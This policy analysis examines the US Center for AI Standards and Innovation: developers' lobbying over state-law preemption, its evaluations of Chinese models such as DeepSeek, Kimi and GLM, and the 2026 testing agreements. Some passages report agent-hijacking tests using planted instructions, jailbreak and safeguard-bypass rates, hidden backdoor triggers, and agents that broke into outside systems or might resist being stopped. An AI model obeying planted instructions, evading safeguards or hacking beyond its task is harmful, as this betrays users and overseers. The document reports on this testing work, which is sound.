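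Lehane also told Bloomberg that the institute could be the main point of contact between the government and the private sector, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* reports that he described testing at a reimagined institute "in exchange for liability protection" from dozens of state AI laws. This sounds broader than the written offer, which covered only state rules on frontier model security.

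OpenAI soon got much of the structure it had asked for. Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and told it to establish voluntary agreements and evaluate foreign systems for back doors. These features all resemble Lehane's proposal, but Lutnick's announcement included no relief from state law. OpenAI may have influenced the design, but Anthropic and Google had also asked for national security evaluations, and officials could have come up with a single point of contact themselves.

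In August 2025 OpenAI sought similar relief from California, in a letter urging the state to avoid duplicate requirements. California could have granted this without Congress, because a state can accept a federal arrangement as sufficient under its own law. Governor Newsom nevertheless signed a new frontier safety law, SB 53, that September.

OpenAI later changed its argument about state laws. In March 2025 it had warned that a "patchwork" of them risked undermining American leadership, and had proposed that voluntary testing take the place of state rules on frontier model security. In a later statement on state and federal action, it called many provisions of a state measure "thoughtful and worthy of support" and proposed incorporating the approaches of existing state laws into federal legislation, a considerable improvement on its March offer. OpenAI still wanted a single national regime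 in which federal agencies led the testing of the most advanced systems, arguing that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise and access.

#### Whether this made testing a bargaining chip

Critics could object that OpenAI's March offer sought a concession in return for testing the company had already promised. Meyer notes that most of the leading firms, including OpenAI, had voluntarily committed to such testing under Biden. OpenAI also had its 2024 agreement with the institute. If testing is important for national security, a company should arguably provide it without demanding that Congress set aside state law.

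According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that he wanted independent audits of developers and an agency to license AI. But in Transformer's reading, OpenAI was making clear by March 2025 that it did not want mandatory testing, evaluations or safety standards.

The offer also included no standard that a model would have to meet. A company would get its protection by taking part, whatever the testers found. If they discovered that a model gave substantial help to someone making a pathogen, they could tell the developer, but Lehane did not propose any duty to fix the problem, and preemption might stop a state from requiring a fix. He also did not say whether a company that later withdrew from testing would lose its protection.

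Dean Ball of the libertarian Mercatus Center, who might be expected to sympathize with an attack on state regulation, said OpenAI's proposal "confuses me a little bit" (The Verge Today, 2025). The article notes that OpenAI offered no national framework to replace the state laws. OpenAI did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that a voluntary scheme needs to give companies a reason to join. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements by March 2025, so an incentive could have helped the institute attract other developers. States also cannot run classified weapons tests, and a developer that has already gone through federal testing could fairly object if several states then wanted to examine the same risks. According to Transformer, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon defended the submission on more practical grounds, saying that OpenAI had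 to work out what the White House would be receptive to.

This reply justifies offering companies some incentive, but not one as large as preempting state law. OpenAI had also asked for classified intelligence, confidentiality and easier contracting, which would have much smaller downsides for the public. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026 although Congress had not preempted state law, so they evidently did not need preemption to sign. A better trade would replace state rules only with comparably effective federal rules.

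However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have threatened to withdraw its existing cooperation. It kept giving CAISI access in 2025 without getting the relief it wanted. The "bargaining chip" description therefore fits the proposal better than it fits OpenAI's conduct.

### Whether developers abandoned the institute

The developers' March 2025 submissions can give the impression that they had abandoned the institute. Platformer concluded from them that the companies had heeded Vice President Vance's warning against "hand-wringing about safety". Of the five developers, only Anthropic clearly asked the administration to keep the institute. OpenAI was also noticeably friendlier to the new administration's priorities in its submission than in the letters it signed in 2024, which stressed trust and safety as well as American leadership.

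But OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the institute through the cuts and the renaming, which contradicts the claim. CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after the renaming. Axios reported that the institute kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards acceleration.

More companies signed up in 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with both the American and British institutes and argued that better evaluation "depends on sustained collaboration" between industry, government and research institutions. Microsoft therefore became more involved with the American institute after the cuts. So did xAI, which had not signed the 2024 letters to Congress.

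Meta's response is the hardest to interpret. It signed both letters in 2024, but apparently did not mention the institute in its March submission and did not join the 2026 agreements. However, it never had a testing agreement, and it hasn't publicly withdrawn its support for giving the institute a legal basis.

The developers' public support for the institute weakened in the spring of 2025, though their support for testing did not. If the administration had closed the institute and moved its work elsewhere in the Commerce Department, it would have gone against Anthropic's request, but OpenAI and Google could still have had most of the testing they asked for.

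## Requests that government test Chinese AI models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. In their submissions to the White House that March, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted the US government to be able to test models like it, though they were worried about different things.

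### What the developers asked for

Anthropic was mainly worried about weapons, and told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. It wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether any powerful new model, foreign or domestic, had capabilities that mattered for national security. Its main proposal for slowing Chinese developers was tighter export controls on chips, which could delay their next model but could not affect the copies of R1 that people already had.

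OpenAI was more worried about the Chinese state. It called DeepSeek state-controlled, compared it with the telecoms company Huawei, and warned that Beijing could force it to hand over users' data or manipulate its models. The testing partnership OpenAI proposed would, among other tasks, compare American models with foreign ones. OpenAI also suggested that the countries with the freest access to American technology should ban Chinese models that create security risks. A spokesperson then said that the company did not want to restrict people from using models like DeepSeek's, and was only proposing conditions for foreign data centres that want American chips.

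Neither company seems to have proposed that a bad test result should automatically bar a model from the United States. OpenAI's suggested ban depended on who made the model, so in principle it could have applied to a Chinese model that did well on every test.

It is unclear whether Microsoft or Meta asked for tests of Chinese models. Microsoft had a commercial reason to be cautious, because it had added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud service within days of the model's release. Google's proposal of "home government" testing, taken literally, would leave the testing of DeepSeek's models to the Chinese government, which Google presumably did not intend.

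### The Action Plan's instruction

According to CAISI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the center to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The center must also assess what American and "adversary" systems can do, how widely people use foreign systems, the state of international competition, and whether foreign systems bring security flaws or malign influence.

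The plan covers more than Anthropic had asked for. It includes adoption and competition, which are questions about markets, and it calls for checking Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The developers may have helped put foreign models on the agenda, but R1 had alarmed officials in Washington enough that they hardly needed prompting.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

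CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

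The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents read, to test how easily the instructions could make the agents act against their users. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

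CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, that November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The report puts the new model's scores beside the earlier ones, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
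| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". This is fair in a comparison with GPT-5, but gpt-oss was the only American model in the group that people could download, as they could DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the full set of scores and lost on the two cyber benchmarks.

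According to the Kimi report, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American company using Kimi in English would therefore encounter much less political slant than the Chinese figure suggests. Kimi also had few users. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same point.

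### DeepSeek V4 and the measurement of lag

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it estimated was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI borrowed its method from the analysis of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

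p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and converts ability into a score on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looks for the American model with a similar ability, in this case GPT-5, and counts the months since its release.

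The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful here. V4 matched or slightly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on a test of scientific reasoning. It was well behind on hacking challenges (32% against 46%) and on PortBench (44% against 60%), in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The eight-month figure averages these quite different gaps, so the cyber results alone are more useful to someone worried about cyberattacks.

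The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests used material that is not public. Keeping the material private makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but outsiders cannot fully check the scores. CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. The cyber score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

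The 2025 finding on cost had reversed. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, another Beijing developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The percentages below come from the report:

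| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 | Not available |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 99.5 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.1 |

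All four models scored close to full marks in mathematics, so that test could no longer distinguish between them. The large gaps were in hacking and on PortBench, which is private.

CAISI did not need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the model from Hugging Face and run it on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's online service, which it warns might give different results. For comparison, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably had to provide these versions, so measuring accurately how far China is behind depends on whether American developers are willing to share their models.

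The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly known attacks on agents worked against it. But when nobody stated a malicious purpose, it never refused to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology result is the closest to what Anthropic raised in March 2025, although CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

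Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot was not yet due to release the weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of what they call the specifics of the model's hosting. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points does not mean much. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

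The institutes also tested K3 on an attack against a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes conclude only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them.

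GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap for DeepSeek V4 in May had been eight months, but that figure was an overall one, not specific to cyber, so the two do not show that the gap halved over the summer. Work by Britain's AI Security Institute is better evidence of a trend. The institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyber, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025.

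These estimates may be the most useful result of the testing. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability four months after closed models, people who run vulnerable systems have about four months to repair them after an American developer first reports that ability.

### Later requests and the copying of American models

American developers returned to the subject when GLM-5.3 was released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 produced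 working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. This roughly fits CAISI's estimate, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in the spring.

The developers' other complaint was about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, and Anthropic made similar accusations against several Chinese companies in 2026. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency also said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" activities (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)).

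CAISI's tests are of limited use for the distillation complaint. They measure what a model can do, while proof of distillation would more likely come from the American companies' own records of who sent them millions of queries. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly on the hardest exploits, but the cause could also be that its developer had less computing power or less interest in hacking.

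### The halt of June 2026

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it looked as if these reports would end. In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that told officials it was important to keep CAISI's power intact.

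Transformer also reports the halt, so there is little reason to doubt it. But CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, less than seven weeks after the earliest possible date of the order to stop. The full report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it that day. The assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. All three models are Chinese, which suggests that the government either lifted the halt or made an exception for Chinese models.

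In November, however, just over seven weeks after the center published its GLM-5.3 assessment, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that the center "has stopped publishing its research". There may have been a second halt, or the Associated Press may have assumed that the June order was still in force. Either way, officials interrupted publication despite the Action Plan's instruction to publish, and, as Transformer notes, no statute requires the center to test foreign models.

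### Whether the tests are fair

The American developers stand to gain from this testing, because customers frightened away from DeepSeek may well end up paying OpenAI instead. OpenAI and Anthropic asked the government to examine rivals that give away the kind of models the two companies sell. Lutnick used the first results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

But a self-serving request can still be a good idea. Without CAISI, much of the public evidence about GLM-5.3's safeguards would come from Anthropic, whose researchers found that a competitor's model failed and their own held up. They may be right, but a buyer has reason to want a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell a rival product. CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese models, such as V4's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to known attacks on agents.

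A more technical complaint is that CAISI compares open models with closed services. OpenAI and Anthropic can put filters around models that run on their servers, but a developer that releases a model's weights cannot make users keep such filters. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as offered to the public, including filters, but tested those of the Chinese models without added filters, as if run privately.

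CAISI's choice is reasonable for measuring how much each model could help a criminal, but it is a poor way to judge whether Chinese developers take less care than American ones, because any open-weight model would be at the same disadvantage. The safeguard tests for GLM-5.2 seem to have included no American open-weight model. Adding one would improve the comparison and would be easy, since CAISI had already used gpt-oss in 2025.

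A testing body could become an instrument of trade policy. CAISI's tasks include arguing against foreign regulation of American technology, and its 2025 announcement contains the phrase "adversary AI". It tells American developers about weaknesses privately so they can fix them, but it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models. If foreign governments come to see its reports as advertising, they will ignore even serious warnings.

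The later reports give some reassurance about this. Their tone is drier than the first report's, and one of them carries the name of the British institute, which has no duty to promote American products. The institute's separate estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber ability also overlaps with CAISI's. This supports the measurements, but not necessarily the choice of what to measure. CAISI tests whether Chinese models repeat their government's talking points, and these reports show no sign of a similar test for American models.

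The tests also leave out much of what OpenAI complained about. A downloaded copy of R1 on an American server does not send data to Beijing, so testing it does not show what DeepSeek does with its app users' data. Ordinary benchmarks could also miss a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave only in rare circumstances.

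## The 2026 testing agreements and the case for a national-security scope

CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, though it can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking. Before May 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements to cooperate. On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and revised terms for those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new terms focus on national security, which suited the Trump administration and resembled what several developers had proposed a year earlier.

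### The new terms beside the old ones

The table compares what the center made public in its 2024 and 2026 announcements. Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, so a term that appears in only one might still be in both sets of agreements.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus revised terms for OpenAI and Anthropic |
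| Access | "Major new models", before and after release | Models before release, with assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Other US agencies | Not mentioned | Their evaluators may take part |
| British institute | Works closely with the US institute on feedback | Not mentioned |
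| Focus of tests | Capabilities and safety risks, "across a range of risk areas" | Capabilities and risks related to national security |
| Use of results | Suggested safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements, and a clearer view within government of AI capabilities and international competition |

The basic terms barely changed. Developers still give access to their models before and after release, and neither announcement sets a minimum time for testing. The agreements are also still voluntary, as a Commerce Department spokesman described them in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

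The clause on safeguards is the most useful addition for testers. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" provide models without the usual safeguards, which describes a practice rather than a requirement. A company could presumably still refuse to provide a particular model this way. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported in 2025 that they had given testers such models.

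Classified testing keeps the secret questions and answers off the developer's servers. But it carries some risk for the developer, which may have to put a copy of an unreleased model on computers it doesn't control.

Officials from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Specialists from the National Security Agency and several other agencies had already helped with the o1 tests in 2024. The taskforce lets a developer reach many agencies through one agreement, as OpenAI had wanted when it asked for a single "front door", but it also means that more people in government learn about the weaknesses of an unreleased product.

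The announcement did not mention Britain, although in 2024 NIST had promised feedback in close collaboration with the British institute. The omission was probably less significant than it looks. Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together, and the two countries' institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement. If the count began with the August 2024 agreements, that is about two a month. The center's description also covers assessments of models already on the market, so it is unclear how many were full tests before release. The public has seen reports on only a few.

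#### What OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated

NIST said the older partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The center did not explain what either company gave up or gained. The most likely change is the shift shown in the table, from safety risks in general to national security.

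According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the July 2025 Action Plan made the center responsible for leading national-security assessments within a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem". NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* describes the May agreements as fulfilling a pledge from that July to vet models for such risks with the companies. The administration had therefore settled the scope about ten months before the three new firms signed.

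Anthropic renegotiated its terms during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in March after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were unresolved when the center announced the new terms. Anthropic may have valued the tests enough to keep them separate from the dispute, or it may have felt that it couldn't risk a conflict with the Commerce Department too.

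The day before the announcement, the press reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. This gave the companies an obvious reason to show that voluntary testing worked. It cannot have been the original reason for the agreements, though, since nobody negotiates terms with five companies overnight. (The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June created only a voluntary process.)

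### Three directors and a missing web page

The center changed leaders twice in the months around the agreements. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but the White House removed him after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing The Washington Post, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

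Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which seems more plausible than a general objection to former employees of AI companies. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked at companies that build them, and the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI. The director of a testing body sees the unreleased models of every company that takes part, so rivals might reasonably be nervous about showing theirs to someone who had recently worked for a competitor. But the normal remedy for a financial conflict is to give up equity.

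His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall announced the May agreements as director and served for three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported his departure on 21 July. The Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who led the Commerce Department office above the center, became acting director.

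It is also uncertain how much any of these directors controlled. CNA, relaying The Information, reports that about six months before October, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. That would be around the time of Burns's removal. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the center an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it can't be very independent if two White House officials help run it.

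A developer has reason to care about this because it signs an agreement with the institution but hands its model to particular people. A company could be happy with Fall's team but uneasy about an office whose instructions depend on who is prevailing in White House disputes. Anthropic had the most reason to worry, because officials who distrusted the company had just removed a director over his links to it.

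The Commerce Department also removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, the month it announced them. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. NIST had also issued the announcement as a bulletin, so the terms stayed on the public record. There is no sign that the removal ended the agreements, and Financial Express still listed all three companies among the center's partners in July. The cause may have been anything from second thoughts about publicity to ordinary web maintenance. Removing the government's description of the agreements still matters because the contracts themselves are not public.

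### Meta and Amazon

Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, which is true only if Meta is excluded. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported on 24 June that the government was asking Meta for access to its models. Meta told Quartz that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

An agreement with Meta would have been less useful in 2024, when many of the company's models were free to download. But Quartz contrasts Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, with the company's open-source Llama models. If Meta keeps its best models closed, the center needs Meta's help to get versions with reduced safeguards, even after the models are released.

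Meta does not appear to have announced an agreement with the center since then, though it has joined other arrangements. It was among the companies that accepted a voluntary framework for government review at the White House in August, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly drafted the separate accord that Trump and several technology executives signed in September. These arrangements may have made an agreement with the center seem less urgent.

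Amazon has apparently not signed a testing agreement with the center either, though it backed the institute in both letters to Congress in 2024. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon attended the September event but did not sign the accord. Microsoft didn't sign the accord either, but it does have a testing agreement, so a missing signature on one document is weak evidence of a missing signature on the other.

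### Why developers favour national-security tests

Microsoft gave the fullest public explanation of its agreement. Google declined to comment beyond the announcement, according to NewsGhana. Most other evidence of developers' reasons comes from what they wrote in 2024 and 2025.

#### Knowledge that only governments have

Microsoft argued that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks has to involve governments, because it depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and the British institute, and by the agencies they work with. Google had made a similar point in its March 2025 submission to the White House, as had OpenAI in its September 2025 account.

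This is a good argument for the weapons tests, where the correct answers are often classified. It is less convincing for the cyber tests, where much of the best knowledge is outside government. The American institute built its 2024 hacking test from public competitions, and Anthropic ran its own attacks on GLM-5.3. Taken strictly, the argument supports a narrower scope than the center has now.

The case for a national-security scope also does not rule out a wider one. Victims report fraud to the police and consumer agencies, for example, so officials know things about how scams work that a developer would struggle to learn. Microsoft doesn't claim that governments should stay out of other subjects. It says it does many kinds of testing itself, and points to its work with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops safety benchmarks. That work includes a project with institutions in India, Japan,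 Korea and Singapore to make its tests work across languages and cultures. This implies that governments would test for catastrophes, while companies and nonprofits would handle most of the rest.

#### The gravity of the harm

Anthropic based its March 2025 submission on the risk that models would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had told Senator Wiener in August 2024 that federal agencies were best placed to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither company ranked harms, but their reasoning probably concerned whether a fault could be corrected in time. A model that helps release a pathogen could contribute to thousands of deaths before anyone corrects the fault, whereas a company can usually repair a biased or careless chatbot after the first complaints. The center's budget of about $15 million a year is also too small to test for every risk.

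That justifies testing for weapons first, but not a rule against testing for anything else. It also doesn't justify excluding tests of whether a model resists human control, since people who take that risk seriously usually consider it at least as grave as a biological attack.

#### Speed

The developers' case for a national-security scope has to be inferred from separate statements. Companies complained about the pace of the British tests in February 2024, according to the Financial Times, and a year later Google proposed a narrow set of "home government" tests. A short, fixed list of risks would make a launch easier to plan.

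But a narrow scope does not guarantee a quick test. A simulated attack on a company network, like the one the institutes used for Kimi K3, takes a lot of work to prepare and review, while a test for bias can consist of thousands of short questions that software submits and grades. Limiting the number of hours would address the companies' complaint more directly than limiting the topics.

#### Licensing and speech

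A broad remit could draw a testing body towards regulation and disputes about what a chatbot may say. Lutnick expressed this worry most clearly, complaining of censorship and regulation when he renamed the institute. Among developers, the nearest equivalent is the July 2024 letter to Congress, in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others praised NIST for having no regulatory authority but did not ask for a narrow scope.

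The worry about speech is reasonable because officials testing a model for political bias must first decide what an unbiased answer is, and a later administration may well decide differently. NIST's research partners saw such a change in 2025, when the emphasis of their cooperation agreement shifted from fairness to "ideological bias". The center already grades the political answers of Chinese models, and a developer has good reason not to want officials grading its own model's answers about an election.

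The worry about licensing is a weaker argument for a narrow scope. In May 2026, officials were considering pre-clearance of new models because of Mythos's hacking ability, which falls within even the narrowest scope anyone has proposed. Weapons and cyberattacks are the risks most likely to persuade a government that it needs a veto, so a developer that wants to avoid licensing gains little by steering the tests towards those risks.

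### What a national-security scope leaves out

Many of the harms people encounter from AI do not involve weapons. A model may rate job applicants differently because of their names, write convincing scam messages to pensioners, repeat someone's private details from its training data, or give terrible advice to a user in distress. A center that tests only for national security could miss all of these problems.

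Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute together, which makes them useful to compare. With CAISI, it is working on adversarial assessments, which probe how a system fails or how someone might misuse it. With the British institute, it is also studying societal resilience, which *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, published by the institute, describes as studying how conversational systems "interact with users in sensitive contexts". The institute took on this subject despite having "Security" in its name, and Microsoft evidently did not insist that governments stay out of it.

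Defenders of the narrow scope can reply that the center should spend its time on what nobody else can test, since other safeguards exist. Consumer protection and discrimination laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. According to Tom's Hardware, the Action Plan also told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. Universities and journalists often test released chatbots for bias, which doesn't require a security clearance.

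This reply is persuasive as long as somebody else does the other tests. Outsiders can start only after release, when millions of people may already be using the model, and a regulator may have neither the staff nor the access to examine it earlier. The reply would also be much weaker if Congress overrode state AI laws in return for federal testing. If the federal tests covered only weapons and hacking, but the override also covered laws on consumer harm, people would lose state protection against that harm and get no federal substitute. OpenAI's written offer of March 2025 avoided the worst of this problem by asking for relief only from state rules on frontier model security.

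#### Loss of control

It is less clear whether loss of control falls within a national-security scope. The term covers cases in which a model pursues something its developer and users did not intend, and perhaps resists their attempts to stop it. Such a model might do serious damage by hacking, so loss of control looks like a national-security matter. But the usual cyber test measures whether a model can break into a system when told to. To learn whether it would do so without being asked, testers have to give it an unrelated task and an opportunity to break in, and then watch what it does.

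The difference between what an AI agent can do and what it will do became concrete in 2026, when agents broke into outside systems during tests. A high score on a hacking benchmark would have shown the developers only that their agents were able to do this. Testers who specialise in weapons may regard the question of whether an agent would do it as a matter for engineers, while the engineers regard anything involving cyberattacks as a matter for security officials.

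In practice, the gap may be smaller than the May announcement suggests. Microsoft describes its work with CAISI as probing "unexpected behaviors", along with misuse and failure, and the 2024 tests already measured how well models could do AI development. NIST also says the agreements are flexible enough to respond to new advances. CAISI could therefore probably test for loss of control under its existing terms, but it could also decide not to, and its partners would have no grounds for complaint.

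### Who wanted the narrow scope

The order of events suggests that the administration did not simply impose the national-security scope. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all proposed national security testing in March 2025, three months before Lutnick gave the center its new tasks and four months before the Action Plan. OpenAI had already singled out CBRN risks as a federal responsibility during the Biden administration. The 2024 tests had also concentrated on biology, hacking and software, although the language of the agreements was broader.

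But a firm can ask the government for weapons tests without asking it to stop other kinds of testing. Google came closest to asking for that with its "narrow set" of tests, while Anthropic wanted to preserve an institute whose remit was still broad. All three firms were also writing to an administration that disliked the word "safety", so they had reason to present whatever testing they wanted as a matter of national security. Five months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed a letter asking Congress for an institute to work on the "resilience and safety" of AI systems in general.

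It is likely that the firms offered the administration a version of testing it could accept, and that the administration then made that version the center's entire remit. None of the five companies seems to have objected publicly. There is even less evidence about Microsoft and xAI, because neither is on record as asking for the national-security scope before agreeing to it. OpenAI returned to the question of scope in its later blueprint for compulsory tests, when it was no longer trying to save a voluntary institute from closure.

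## The June 2026 executive order and the dispute over who should test

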